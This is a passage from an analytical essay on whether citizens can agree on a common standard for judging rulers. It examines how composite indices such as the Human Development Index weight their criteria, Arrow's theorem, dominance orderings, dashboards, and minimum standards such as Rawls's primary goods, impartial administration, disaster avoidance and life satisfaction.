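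Not all of these gaps reflect lasting differences in values. In May 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 80 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats called inflation a very big problem. By April 2026, with a Republican there, 55 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats did. Few people can have changed their minds so quickly about how much stable prices matter. Many were probably judging the president or reacting to what their own side was saying.

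Apparent agreement among citizens can also be misleading. In July 2026, 28 per cent of Americans told Gallup (2026) that the government or poor leadership was the country's most important problem, the same share as for all economic problems combined. They may have had different leaders in mind. Similarly, two people who both list immigration as a priority may want opposite policies.

Survey questions that force a choice between goals come closer to showing how much weight people give each one. The Miami Herald reported a Gallup poll in which about 58 per cent of Americans said protecting the environment should take priority over economic growth. In the American part of the World Values Survey (2024), carried out in 2017, 1,972 of 2,596 respondents said freedom was more important than equality, and 600 said the reverse. But these answers don't show how much growth or equality people would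 give up.

### Failures that nearly everyone punishes

Citizens agree much more about bad government than these surveys might suggest. Hardly anyone wants officials to steal, the electricity to fail or the economy to collapse. These are valence issues, and they give voters part of the shared index that Ferejohn's model requires. Ferejohn noted that the economy had a major effect on whether governments kept office in virtually every country studied.

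Voters have sometimes punished such failures severely. Ireland's governing party, Fianna Fáil, won about 42 per cent of first-preference votes in 2007 and about 17 per cent in 2011, after the banking system collapsed and the country needed an international bailout. In South Africa, the African National Congress lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 for the first time since apartheid ended, after years of power cuts, high unemployment and corruption scandals. A single election can't show which failure lost a party the most votes, but a fall on the Irish scale requires people with very different values to turn against the government.

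Party loyalty weakens this kind of judgment without removing it. In July 2026, 41 per cent of Republicans and 10 per cent of Democrats rated the American economy as excellent or good, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). But when the pandemic struck between January and April 2020, positive ratings fell from 81 to 37 per cent among Republicans, even though their own party held the presidency, and from 39 to 11 per cent among Democrats.

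In the three-voter example, suppose that 50 of the 90 units are things everyone values equally, such as honest officials and a reliable power supply. If Vera, Tomas and Ines all refuse to re-elect a ruler who provides less than 50, and none of them gives up this demand for a private favour, the ruler has to provide those 50 units to be re-elected. Only the other 40 can be lost to bidding among the voters. A government that avoids slumps, blackouts and scandals would meet the shared demand, but it could still favour Vera's priorities over Tomas's or neglect both.

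## Is there a neutral way to combine several criteria into one score?

In Ferejohn's model, voters control a ruler best when they share an index, but Ferejohn did not explain how they would agree on one. If they care about more than total output, they need a composite index, a single number that combines several weighted indicators. They would have many examples to draw on. *Evaluating governance indexes* (Gisselquist 2013) cites a count of more than 100 projects and databases that measure governance or some part of it.

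The economist Martin Ravallion, in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), calls an index a "mashup" if its producer is largely free to choose the weights and, where data exist, the variables. One example is *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries, which put Finland first. When Ravallion put all the weight on health, Finland fell to 17th. When he put it all on economic dynamism, China rose from 66th to 13th. A neutral method of choosing weights would prevent arguments over which weights to use, and index builders have tried several ways to find one.

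### Where the weights could come from

Giving every criterion the same weight is not neutral, because the result depends on how the scorer divides up the list. If the criteria are growth, liberty, burglary and robbery, crime gets half the weight, but merging burglary and robbery into one criterion reduces that to a third. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the independent High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed, calls equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

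A computer can also derive weights from the data. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of indicators, called the first component, that captures the most variation between rulers. Suppose that burglary and robbery have a correlation of 0.8, and that each has a correlation of only 0.1 with liberty. If the scorer uses the weights from the first component, the two crimes get about 45 per cent each and liberty gets 11 per cent. Liberty gets so little because it is only weakly correlated with the two crimes, regardless of how much it matters.

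Statisticians disagree about how to weight correlated measures. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators give more weight to sources that agree with one another, which makes sense if they are all imperfect measures of the same thing. *Measuring world governance* (Pinar, 2013) describes the opposite practice of giving correlated indicators less weight, to avoid counting the same thing twice. Pinar instead looks for the weights that give countries the highest and least volatile scores. This is a charitable way to judge governments, and a harsher critic could look for the weights that give the lowest scores.

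Market prices have a better claim to be neutral, because they reflect what people actually pay. Gross domestic product (GDP) uses them as weights, and Ravallion thinks this is defensible for measuring national income when markets work well. But liberty and clean government have no market price. Economists therefore estimate how much people would pay for such things, which depends on how much money they have. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, economists put the value of a statistical life at $5 million. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* cites estimates of this value that range from 120 to 180 times a country's GDP per person. At 150 times, preventing one death is valued at $7.5 million where GDP per person is $50,000, but only $750,000 where it is $5,000.

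A ruler of the poorer country would then have to save ten lives to get as much credit as a ruler of the richer country would for saving one. The scorer could correct this by giving extra weight to poor people's money, but the size of that weight depends on the scorer's inequality aversion. Vera's value of 1 would make lives in the two countries count equally, while Tomas's value of 2 would make each life in the poorer country count ten times as much as one in the richer country.

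The weights that experts choose can have large consequences. The World Bank divides cheap loans among poor countries using its staff's ratings of each government's policies and institutions. Its formula gives governance 68 per cent of the weight, the other three groups of ratings 24 per cent between them, and the performance of the Bank's existing projects the remaining 8 per cent. Ravallion estimates that this formula gave 16 of the 77 countries at least 20 per cent more in loans than equal weights would have, and 15 others at least 20 per cent less.

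Evidence can help set such weights when the purpose is clear. If the Bank wants its loans to reduce poverty, researchers can study how far good governance helps. But growth, equality and liberty are themselves among the things citizens want from a ruler, so experts can't settle their weights by finding out which best serves some further goal. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP also warns that the weights will depend on who the organisers listen to and how they frame the questions.

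The remaining candidate is the average of citizens' own weights. In the earlier example, Government A scored 8 on health and 4 on schooling, Government B scored 5 and 6, and B won whenever schooling got more than 60 per cent of the weight. Suppose three parents would give schooling 65, 65 and 20 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so A wins by 6 to 5.5, although two of the three parents rank B first. If the scorer uses the median, 65 per cent, B wins by 5.65 to 5.4. Someone committed to democracy could reasonably prefer the average, because it takes account of how far the third parent is from the other two, or the median, because it follows the majority.

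Some researchers use life satisfaction surveys to infer how much weight citizens give each criterion, by estimating how much income, health and other conditions contribute to satisfaction. This avoids asking people to state the weights themselves. But Tomas's objection to detention without trial doesn't depend on whether such detention makes the average person less satisfied.

### What is a year of life worth in the Human Development Index?

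Even the people who design an index can overlook what its weights imply. The best-known example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person. At first UNDP converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the ordinary average. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so that a country could no longer fully make up for a very poor result on one criterion by doing well on another.

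Any index that includes both income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) puts this price, under the new HDI formula, at $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that cut Zimbabwe's life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its HDI if it also raised average annual income by 52 cents.

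Zimbabwe's figure is low because its average income, $176, was barely above the $163 that the formula used as a minimum. That made its income score almost zero, and when one of three scores is almost zero, raising another hardly changes their product. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to match the country with the second-lowest HDI, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

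A dollar does more good in a poor country, so an index that puts a lower dollar price on a year of life there doesn't necessarily undervalue poor people's lives. But that can't explain the whole gap. The price was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher. As a share of income, a year of life was worth less than 0.3 per cent in Zimbabwe and about 10 per cent in rich countries.

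Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that critics were wrong to treat these figures as values. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, not everything a society cares about. On this view, the large differences in price show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. *The HDI 2010* (Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, 2011) sets out UNDP's defence at greater length.

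Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that UNDP had changed the formula because the old one allowed one criterion to substitute perfectly for another. That is a complaint about trade-offs, so UNDP could hardly say that trade-offs didn't matter. This reply seems right, because even an index limited to capabilities has to compare the capabilities gained from a longer life with those gained from a higher income.

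Ravallion preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty, under which the monetary value of an extra year of life rises only mildly with income. It would have moved New Zealand from third place to 18th and Qatar from 38th to third. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* argues that Chakravarty's formula has more sensible trade-offs but the HDI gives more sensible rankings, and proposes a way to get both. But anyone who calls a ranking sensible must already have some idea of which countries are doing well.

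UNDP kept the geometric mean and the equal weights. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the minimum income is now $100 and the maximum is $75,000. If Y is income per person and L is life expectancy, the current formula implies that:

price of a year of life = Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

In 2023, Benin had an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, so one more year of life expectancy was worth about $340 of income in the score, or 9 per cent of the country's income. In a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, it would be worth about $6,200, or 10 per cent. These values are much closer to a constant share of income than those of 2010, although they still fall steeply for countries near the minimum income. Above $75,000, extra income adds nothing to the score, so it cannot make up for a shorter life. Nine countries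 were above that limit in 2023.

### Could the criteria vote?

A scorer might try to avoid weights by treating each criterion as a voter and ranking one ruler above another if most criteria favour the first. Suppose three new rulers, A, B and C, come out in these orders:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | A | B | C |
| Liberty | B | C | A |
| Security | C | A | B |

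Comparing rulers on several criteria may produce no winner. For example, ruler A may beat B on growth and security, while B beats C on growth and liberty, and C beats A on liberty and security. Each ruler then loses to one of the others by two criteria to one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three rulers, and the scorer knows only the order in which each criterion places them. No method of ranking them can meet all four of these conditions:

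- It produces a complete ranking, without circles, whatever the orders are.
- If every criterion puts one ruler above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The ranking of any two rulers depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Majority comparison fails the first condition. Strict priority for liberty, which ranked Government R first, fails the last condition because any difference in liberty between two rulers overrides all the other criteria.

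Another method is to average each ruler's places, as the World Bank's former Doing Business index did with countries' rankings on ten indicators. This fails the third condition. Suppose J is ahead of K on growth and liberty, and K is ahead of J on security. With only these two rulers, J's places add up to 4 and K's to 5, so J wins with the lower total. Now add L and M, who are worse than K on everything but better than J on security. J's places now add up to 6 and K's still to 5, so K wins. Adding L and M has reversed the order of J and K, although neither J's results nor K's have changed.

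### Does putting the criteria on a common scale help?

Arrow's theorem no longer applies if the scorer knows how far apart the rulers are and can compare a gap on one criterion with a gap on another. Adding up the scores then gives a complete ranking and meets the other three conditions as well. Suppose the three rulers' results were as follows:

| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 3% | 2% | 1% |
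| Liberty score out of 100 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Homicides per 100,000 people | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The scorer has to convert these to a common scale before adding them up, usually by choosing a worst result that counts as 0 and a best that counts as 1. The next table uses three sets of end points and gives the three criteria equal weight each time.

| Growth, worst to best | Liberty, worst to best | Homicides, worst to best | A | B | C | Ahead |
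|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 0 to 100 | 50 to 0 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | A |
| 0 to 10% | 50 to 100 | 50 to 0 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | B |
| 0 to 10% | 0 to 100 | 10 to 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 | C |

Each ruler comes first on one set of scales. Shortening a scale makes each unit count for more. Preventing one homicide per 100,000 people adds five times as much to the security score when the scale's worst value is 10 as when it is 50. Choosing the end points is therefore another way of choosing the weights, and the scorer can do it without discussing how much a life is worth compared with growth.

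The geometric mean removes part of this problem. Changing the maximum life expectancy multiplies every country's HDI by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same as long as no country reaches the maximum. The minimum still matters. UNDP sets it at 20 years because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century. If it were 40, the index's implied value for an extra year of life in Benin would rise from about $340 to $670. Historical life expectancy data can't show which of those values is right.

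### What happens when people set their own weights?

The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, is a website where visitors rate the importance of 11 topics from 0 to 5 and compare countries using those ratings. The topics are housing, income, jobs, community, education, environment, civic engagement, health, life satisfaction, safety and work-life balance. The OECD doesn't publish an overall ranking. Ravallion, who complains that most producers of composite indices make it hard to test different weights, calls the website excellent.

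The OECD could turn the average of its website visitors' ratings into an official ranking, but that would replace many users' own weights with other people's. The website works because its visitors don't have to agree, whereas people who want to choose one ruler have to reach a common decision.

Users' choices are also limited because the OECD chose the topics and the indicators for each. Someone who rates one topic 5 and the other ten 1 gives that topic only a third of the total weight, and can raise its share much further only by setting other topics to zero. Tomas couldn't give any weight to detention without trial, because none of the 11 topics covers it.

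### How many comparisons can do without exact weights?

A more modest approach is to rank two rulers only when the result doesn't depend on the weights. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who thinks that more of each criterion is better should then prefer the dominant record, whatever weights they use. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others undecided. Amartya Sen recommended this approach for comparing income distributions in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), relying on the judgments that several reasonable measures share. He saw no reason to insist on a complete ranking when the concept of inequality is itself incomplete.

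Dominance, where one record is better than another on every criterion, becomes rarer as criteria are added. If the criteria are unrelated, the chance that one of two records dominates the other halves with each criterion after the first. But criteria are often related. For example, people in rich countries also tend to live longer and have more schooling. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of criteria and results that follow a bell curve.

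| Number of criteria | Comparisons settled if criteria are unrelated | Comparisons settled if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 31 | About one in a billion | 6% |

With three criteria and a correlation of 0.8, dominance would settle about 69 per cent of comparisons. A partial ordering can therefore capture many broad differences in development. It will be less useful for the conflicts that divide Vera and Tomas, where a gain on one criterion often comes with a loss on another.

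Citizens who agree that some weights are too extreme can settle more cases. Governments P, Q and R scored 9, 6 and 3 on security and 5, 7 and 8 on liberty, so none of them dominates another. But suppose everyone accepts that security should have between 35 and 60 per cent of the weight. At 35 per cent, P gets 6.4, Q gets 6.65 and R gets 6.25. At 60 per cent, they get 7.4, 6.4 and 5. R is last at both ends, and therefore everywhere between them, so citizens can agree that P and Q both rank above R. They can't yet rank P against Q, because Q leads at 35 per cent and P leads at 60. If the range were 45 to 60 per cent, P would lead throughout, and they could rank all three.

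*Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou 2013) uses a more general version of this test, which the economist James Foster and colleagues had developed. The scorer starts with one set of weights and chooses a number ε between 0 and 1 (unrelated to inequality aversion) to reflect how doubtful those weights are. Every weight must then be at least 1 − ε times its starting value. With three equal weights and an ε of 0.25, for example, each criterion must get at least 25 per cent and can get at most 50. A comparison is robust if every set of weights that meets this condition gives the same order.

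Many close comparisons fail this test. In one of Athanassoglou's examples, one alternative scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four criteria, and another scores 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. With equal weights, the second is ahead by 2.625 to 2.5. But the first is ahead for 9 per cent of the permitted weights when ε is only 0.1, and for 46 per cent when every set of weights is allowed. Athanassoglou then treats each set of weights as a voter and looks for the ranking that disagrees least with these voters. This produces an answer for every pair, but it gives every set of weights an equal vote, regardless of how many citizens hold it.

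Tests of published indices give mixed results. Researchers who examined the Environmental Performance Index found that the ranks of 60 of its 163 countries depended strongly on the index's assumptions. They considered the other 103 ranks reasonably reliable, though even these could vary by up to 20 places. A team led by Bjørn Høyland found that the Human Development Index was much better at identifying countries with very low human development than at identifying the top ten. No country had more than a 75 per cent chance of being in the top ten.

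Gisselquist, who helped to design an index of African governance, thinks critics worry too much about correct weighting and too little about whether an index has a clear concept and measures what it should. This is good advice where the indicators move together. Pinar reports correlations above 0.9 among the World Bank's six governance indicators, so changing their weights will usually make little difference. But growth, equality and liberty can move in opposite directions, and then a clear concept won't be enough to rank rulers.

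Choosing a range of weights also means deciding whose views to leave out. A range that gives security at least 35 per cent of the weight excludes anyone who gives liberty strict priority, and no range of weights can express Tomas's constraint against detention without trial. A wider range covers more citizens' views but leaves more pairs of rulers unranked.

### Reporting each criterion separately

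A dashboard reports results on each criterion separately instead of combining them. In May 2026, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed one with 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness, greenhouse gas emissions and the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent. The group also wanted one or more headline numbers to go with it, but couldn't agree on any. According to the United Nations (2026), some governments want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index.

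A dashboard can show that a country has become richer and less equal, which a composite index might hide. Officials can also use it to find the problem they need to fix. Vera and Tomas could both accept every figure on it and apply their own weights.

They might still object to what the proposed dashboard leaves out. It has two indicators for human rights, one on discrimination and harassment and the other on violence by partners. The experts decided that numbers could not meaningfully capture violations such as torture and forced disappearances, and recommended monitoring these in other ways. None of the 31 indicators covers imprisonment without trial, elections or press freedom, so the dashboard would show El Salvador's fall in homicides but not its mass detentions.

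The choice of criteria can matter as much as the weights. *China enters very high human development group* (Shen, 2026) reports that China's HDI reached 0.813 in 2025, ranking 74th in the world. The HDI has no criterion for political freedom, so one-party rule doesn't lower that score. Adding a criterion can also erase a difference that seemed obvious. *Human Development Report 2026* (UNDP, 2026) introduces an index of countries' relationship with nature. Countries with low human development score 0.62 on it, and those with very high human development score 0.61.

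Readers can also bring weights back without noticing. Six of the 31 indicators concern equity and inclusion, and only one measures life satisfaction. A journalist who counts how many indicators improved under a government gives equity and inclusion six times the weight of life satisfaction.

A reader who avoids that mistake still has to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses. That may not matter much to officials deciding which problem to tackle next, but voters choosing a ruler need an overall judgment and a way to combine their judgments with everyone else's. If one citizen ranks the rulers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, comparing the rulers by majority vote produces the same cycle as before, with citizens in place of criteria.

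## Is there a minimum standard of good government that everyone shares?

Citizens who can't agree on how to combine every criterion might still agree on a few things that any decent government must do. A standard limited to those things would ignore much of each ruler's record, so it might fail to separate many rulers, just as a wider range of weights does. Four proposed standards show how serious these limits are in practice.

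### All-purpose means

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, looked for agreement on means instead of ends. His primary goods are basic rights and liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. Rawls thought a monk and a stockbroker both had reason to want these goods, however different the lives they wanted. A scorer could check how well a government supplies them without asking what citizens do with them.

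Two philosophers objected in 1973 that primary goods such as income and liberty help some ways of life more than others. Thomas Nagel argued that they suit people whose plans depend on private resources better than people who think a good life requires a certain kind of community. For example, a devout farmer may want to live in a village where everyone keeps the sabbath, but higher incomes and wider liberties give the neighbours the means to leave or to open their shops on the holy day. Adina Schwartz made a similar case in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). According to Adrian Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz thought that a socialist could not accept a society built on a preference for more wealth over less.

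Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. The socialist can give money away, but can't avoid living among people who chase it. Rawls later changed his account of these goods, partly in response to critics. In an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he described them as what people need as free and equal citizens who can form and revise their own aims. This explains the list better, but it appeals to an ideal of citizenship that the farmer may not share.

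In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own values. Piper thinks the critics of 1973 misread it by treating these people as ordinary individuals who will later discover their convictions and regret the choice. Even if Piper is right, this doesn't help someone designing a score, because real citizens already know their convictions.

Sen raised a different problem in a 1979 lecture, which is that people with equal goods can still have unequal lives. A wheelchair user with the same income as a neighbour may be unable to get to work. Sen proposed measuring capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, drew up a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health, play and political participation, and argued that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold on each. She defends the list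 as neutral because people can choose not to use a capability, as when someone with enough food fasts or someone with a vote stays at home on election day.

Some people object to others even having an option. A community that thinks women should not hold office will count women's political participation as a loss. Nussbaum can answer that disapproving of an option gives nobody the right to take it from others. That is a good moral argument for a liberal view, but it doesn't show that the view's opponents share it. Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities and left the choice to public debate. This imposes less on people, but the scorer has no standard until the debate is over.

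A list of goods also doesn't determine who should get them. The poorer half of the country had £24,000 a year when Governor A left office and £32,000 when B did. Rawls would judge by this worst-off group and choose B. If the scorer uses a threshold instead, the answer depends on where they set it. Both governors pass if a decent life costs £20,000, but only B passes if it costs £30,000.

### Impartial administration

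*What Is Quality of Government?* (Rothstein and Teorell, 2008) describes two run-down cafés near an airport in St Lucia. They have excellent food and a view of the beach, but hardly any customers. The women who run them would like to put in proper tables and chairs, but they don't own the land, so the authorities could evict them at any time. They also doubt they could afford to bribe the health inspectors.

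Rothstein and Teorell think governments like this lack impartiality. Officials who carry out a law should consider only the facts about a person or case that the law specifies in advance. A pension office meets this standard if it pays everyone who qualifies, and fails if it pays members of the ruling party first. The standard doesn't determine how large the pension should be, and Rothstein and Teorell say there is no impartial way to choose between higher pensions and more support for families with children. Vera and Tomas could therefore both demand an honest pension office while still disagreeing about pensions.

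Many people outside rich democracies seem to accept this standard. *Making development work* (2015), a report by Rothstein and Marcus Tannenberg for EBA, a Swedish expert group on aid, describes a 2006 survey of 25,086 people in 18 African countries. A clear majority called each of three acts by an official wrong and punishable: demanding an extra payment for a service, giving a job to an unqualified relative, and putting a development project where his friends and supporters live. In a survey of Indian villagers, 77 per cent thought it very important that civil servants treat everyone equally and never take bribes.

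*Quality of Government (QoG) as Impartiality* (Nistotskaya, 2020) describes a study of 32 democracies by Stefan Dahlberg and Sören Holmberg. The study found that people's satisfaction with how democracy worked depended more on impartial administration than on how closely the government matched their politics.

The best-known objection to impartiality as a standard of good government is that officials can apply an unjust law impartially. The most extreme example is a Nazi extermination camp run strictly by the rules. EBA answers that Nazi Germany was full of favouritism and improvised decisions. That makes the example unrealistic, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a camp that was run impartially. Rothstein, in *What is the opposite of corruption?*, accepts that fair procedures make just results likely but don't guarantee them.

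Rothstein and Teorell (2008) argue that a state with apartheid-type laws can't have high-quality government, however impartial its bureaucrats are, because such laws violate the political equality that should govern access to power. Their standard rules out apartheid by requiring democracy as well as impartiality, so it loses the support of people who admire Singapore's clean but undemocratic government. It also doesn't rule out every law that citizens might consider unjust. If an elected parliament lets the police hold any suspect for four weeks, police who apply the law to everyone alike are acting impartially, even if a suspect objects to the law itself.

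*Quality of Government* (Agnafors 2013) proposes a definition that includes moral content along with efficiency, stability, the rule of law and several other values. Rothstein asks how this approach would rate a country with highly moral laws and no rule of law. To answer, a scorer would have to weight the values against each other, and would lose the advantage of a single shared standard. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, takes a simpler approach and treats high-quality government and morally good government as separate questions.

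Strict impartiality may not always benefit the people who have most to fear from biased officials. Nistotskaya reports a 2019 study by Kohei Suzuki and Mehmet Demircioglu in which greater impartiality lowered the ratings that people with little education and income gave to public schools and health care. The researchers recommend more flexible administration for vulnerable citizens. Rothstein and Teorell already allow some flexibility. They would consider a nurse who spends more time with sicker patients impartial, but not an official who bends the rules out of sympathy.

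### Avoiding disaster

People may find it easier to agree about what governments must prevent. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, calls war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemics and genocide "primary bads". Vera and Tomas can both want to avoid these without sharing any positive goal. Williams, in a Durham University thesis, defends a "cautious liberalism" that puts avoiding harm before promoting justice, mainly because citizens have good reason to doubt whether political decisions promote justice.

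People can agree that something is terrible and still disagree about how to judge a government that experienced it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government could have shortened the war by surrendering. A score that only counted years of war would have rewarded it for doing so.

Almost every ruler also meets the standard. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which UN agencies and aid organisations use, defines a famine as occurring when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. Between 2011 and 2025, its analysts confirmed famines only in parts of Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza. Civil war is more common, but Rothstein and Teorell cite research which found that strong autocracies and full democracies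 were both less prone to it than the regimes in between. Avoiding civil war therefore does little to show which of the two systems governs better.

A government can meet the standard of preventing famine while its high ordinary death rate kills more people over time than a famine would. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared India and China. India had avoided major famines since independence, while China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed almost 30 million people by the estimate they used. But in the mid-1980s India's ordinary death rate was 12 per thousand people a year, and China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million more deaths a year, or about as many every eight years as in China's famine.

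Luck makes a clean record even less informative. Suppose a careful ruler has a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster each year and a reckless one has a 2 per cent chance. The careful ruler has a 96 per cent chance of getting through eight years without a disaster, and the reckless ruler has an 85 per cent chance. After eight years without one, a voter who at first thought both types equally likely should be only 53 per cent confident that the ruler is careful. A disaster in that time would be stronger evidence, and should make the voter 79 per cent confident that the ruler is reckless.

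Two rulers who both meet the minimum standard could differ in almost everything else citizens care about. Governors A and B avoided famine, civil war and mass killing, and so did Governments P, Q and R. In El Salvador, governments both before and after the mass arrests avoided famine and civil war, so neither the fall in homicides nor the detentions affects a government's result on those two tests.

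Supporters can reply that the standard is meant to exclude the worst rulers, and that this matters more than ranking the rest. They are surely right where a ruler might start a civil war. They could also make the standard more sensitive by measuring how bad each disaster was, but citizens would then have more to disagree about. Suppose an epidemic under one ruler kills 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived another 5 years on average, and an epidemic under another kills 400 who would have lived another 30. Citizens could disagree about which was worse, because more people died under the first ruler but more years of life were lost under the second (12,000, compared with 5,000).

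### Life satisfaction

The British economist Richard Layard proposed a standard by which we should be able to rank nearly every ruler. In *Happiness* (2005), he argued that governments should aim to make people happier and that we can compare everything else they do by its effect on happiness. He pointed out that we can explain why we want health or money, but we need no further reason for wanting to be happy.

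In practice, researchers usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The question seems neutral because each person answers by their own values. If Vera cares most about prosperity and Tomas about freedom, each can answer accordingly without persuading the other. In guidance published in 2021, the British Treasury valued a one-point rise in one person's satisfaction for one year at about £13,000, in 2019 prices.

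Voters already behave to some extent as Layard would like. In a 2020 study of four decades of European elections, the political scientist George Ward found that a country's average life satisfaction predicted the governing parties' vote share better than standard economic measures did.

Measuring life satisfaction could also make part of the dispute over Governors A and B factual. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, A produces the higher average. If extra money loses its effect faster than that, as the British life satisfaction data suggest, B may produce the higher average. But Tomas could still object to using the average. He might prefer a country where everybody answers 5.9 to one where half the people answer 4 and half answer 8, which averages 6.

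A more common objection is that people adapt to bad conditions. Sen has argued for decades that someone who has been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little. A ruler could then get a good score by lowering people's expectations. Recent evidence suggests that people also change how they use the scale when rating their lives. In *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2025), the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik point out that Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war. Prati and Senik compared people's current answers with how they rated their own past lives, and used the difference to correct for this change. On the corrected figures, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although their ordinary answers had barely changed.

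Adaptation has limits, though. Long-running German surveys show that people who lose their jobs often don't fully regain their earlier satisfaction, even after several years. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, the average answer was 7.74 in Finland and 1.36 in Afghanistan, so Afghans had not become content with their conditions. The surveys seem able to detect extreme misery, but a scorer should be careful about using them to judge slow improvements, or a war people have partly adjusted to. Prati and Senik's correction may help, if people remember their past lives accurately.

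People also want things other than satisfaction. Rawls rejected happiness as the sole measure of well-being because, as *The Theory of Justice as Fairness* explains, he thought people pursue many ends, and some would put a life of integrity above a happy one. In a 2012 study, the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary options, such as a job with more pay and one with more sleep, and to predict which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time. Well-being is evidently a large part of what people want, but in about one case in six they did not choose the option they expected to make them happier or more satisfied.

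Layard's supporters can answer that life satisfaction is a judgment as well as a feeling. Someone who gives up comfort for a principle may be tired and poor and still rate their life a 9. This is a good reply about people's own lives, but Tomas mainly objects to what the police do to strangers. Suppose four-week detentions make a million residents feel safer and raise their satisfaction by 0.02 points each for a year, but lower the satisfaction of 5,000 innocent detainees by 4 points each for a month. Over the year, the total gain is 20,000 points and the total loss is about 1,700, so the policy scores very well, although Tomas thinks no government may adopt it.

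Small differences in life satisfaction between countries also mean little. Denmark and Iceland came second and third in the 2025 report, 0.006 points apart. If each country's average comes from 3,000 answers with a typical spread, a gap of less than about 0.1 points could easily be due to chance.

### When does wide agreement cost precision?

The table applies the four standards to two of the earlier disputes. P jailed suspects without trial and had less crime, while Q relied on trials.

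| Standard | Governors A and B | Governments P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Primary goods, with Rawls's priorities | B | Q |
| Impartial administration | Depends on how officials applied the law | Depends on how officials applied the law |
| Avoiding disaster | Both pass | Both pass |
| Average life satisfaction | Whichever has the higher survey average | Whichever has the higher survey average |

Standards based on primary goods or life satisfaction can identify the better ruler in both disputes, but each requires some citizens to set aside what they care about most. Hardly anyone objects to avoiding disaster as a standard, but it doesn't identify a better ruler in either dispute. Impartiality can separate the rulers if their officials behaved differently, but it can't settle whether growth should come before equality, or safety before trials.

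These cases fit the expected pattern, in which more widely accepted standards decide fewer comparisons between rulers. But a standard can also separate more rulers when they differ more on what it measures. People in many countries agree that officials shouldn't take bribes, but officials in many countries still do. EBA compares politics to football, where fans need an impartial referee but never cheer for one. Because impartiality has no natural supporters, governments often neglect it, so a scorer can learn a lot by measuring it. Uganda once scored 99 out of 100 for its anti-corruption rules, but it ranked 142nd of 175 countries in a 2014 index of perceived corruption.

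The same standard is less useful where nearly every government meets it. In the 2005 edition of that index, the four Nordic countries that Rothstein and Teorell discuss came second, fourth, sixth and eighth. A Dane choosing between two honest parties will learn little from their records on bribery, but bribery could be the most important difference between two governments for a café owner in St Lucia. Similarly, avoiding civil war is a demanding test in a country that is close to one.

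A standard can also be both controversial and useless. A rule that rulers must belong to the national church would offend many citizens, but if every candidate belonged, it would not distinguish between them. So choosing a standard that fewer people accept doesn't guarantee a more informative score.

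## Does disagreement over aims defeat the case for rule by the wise?

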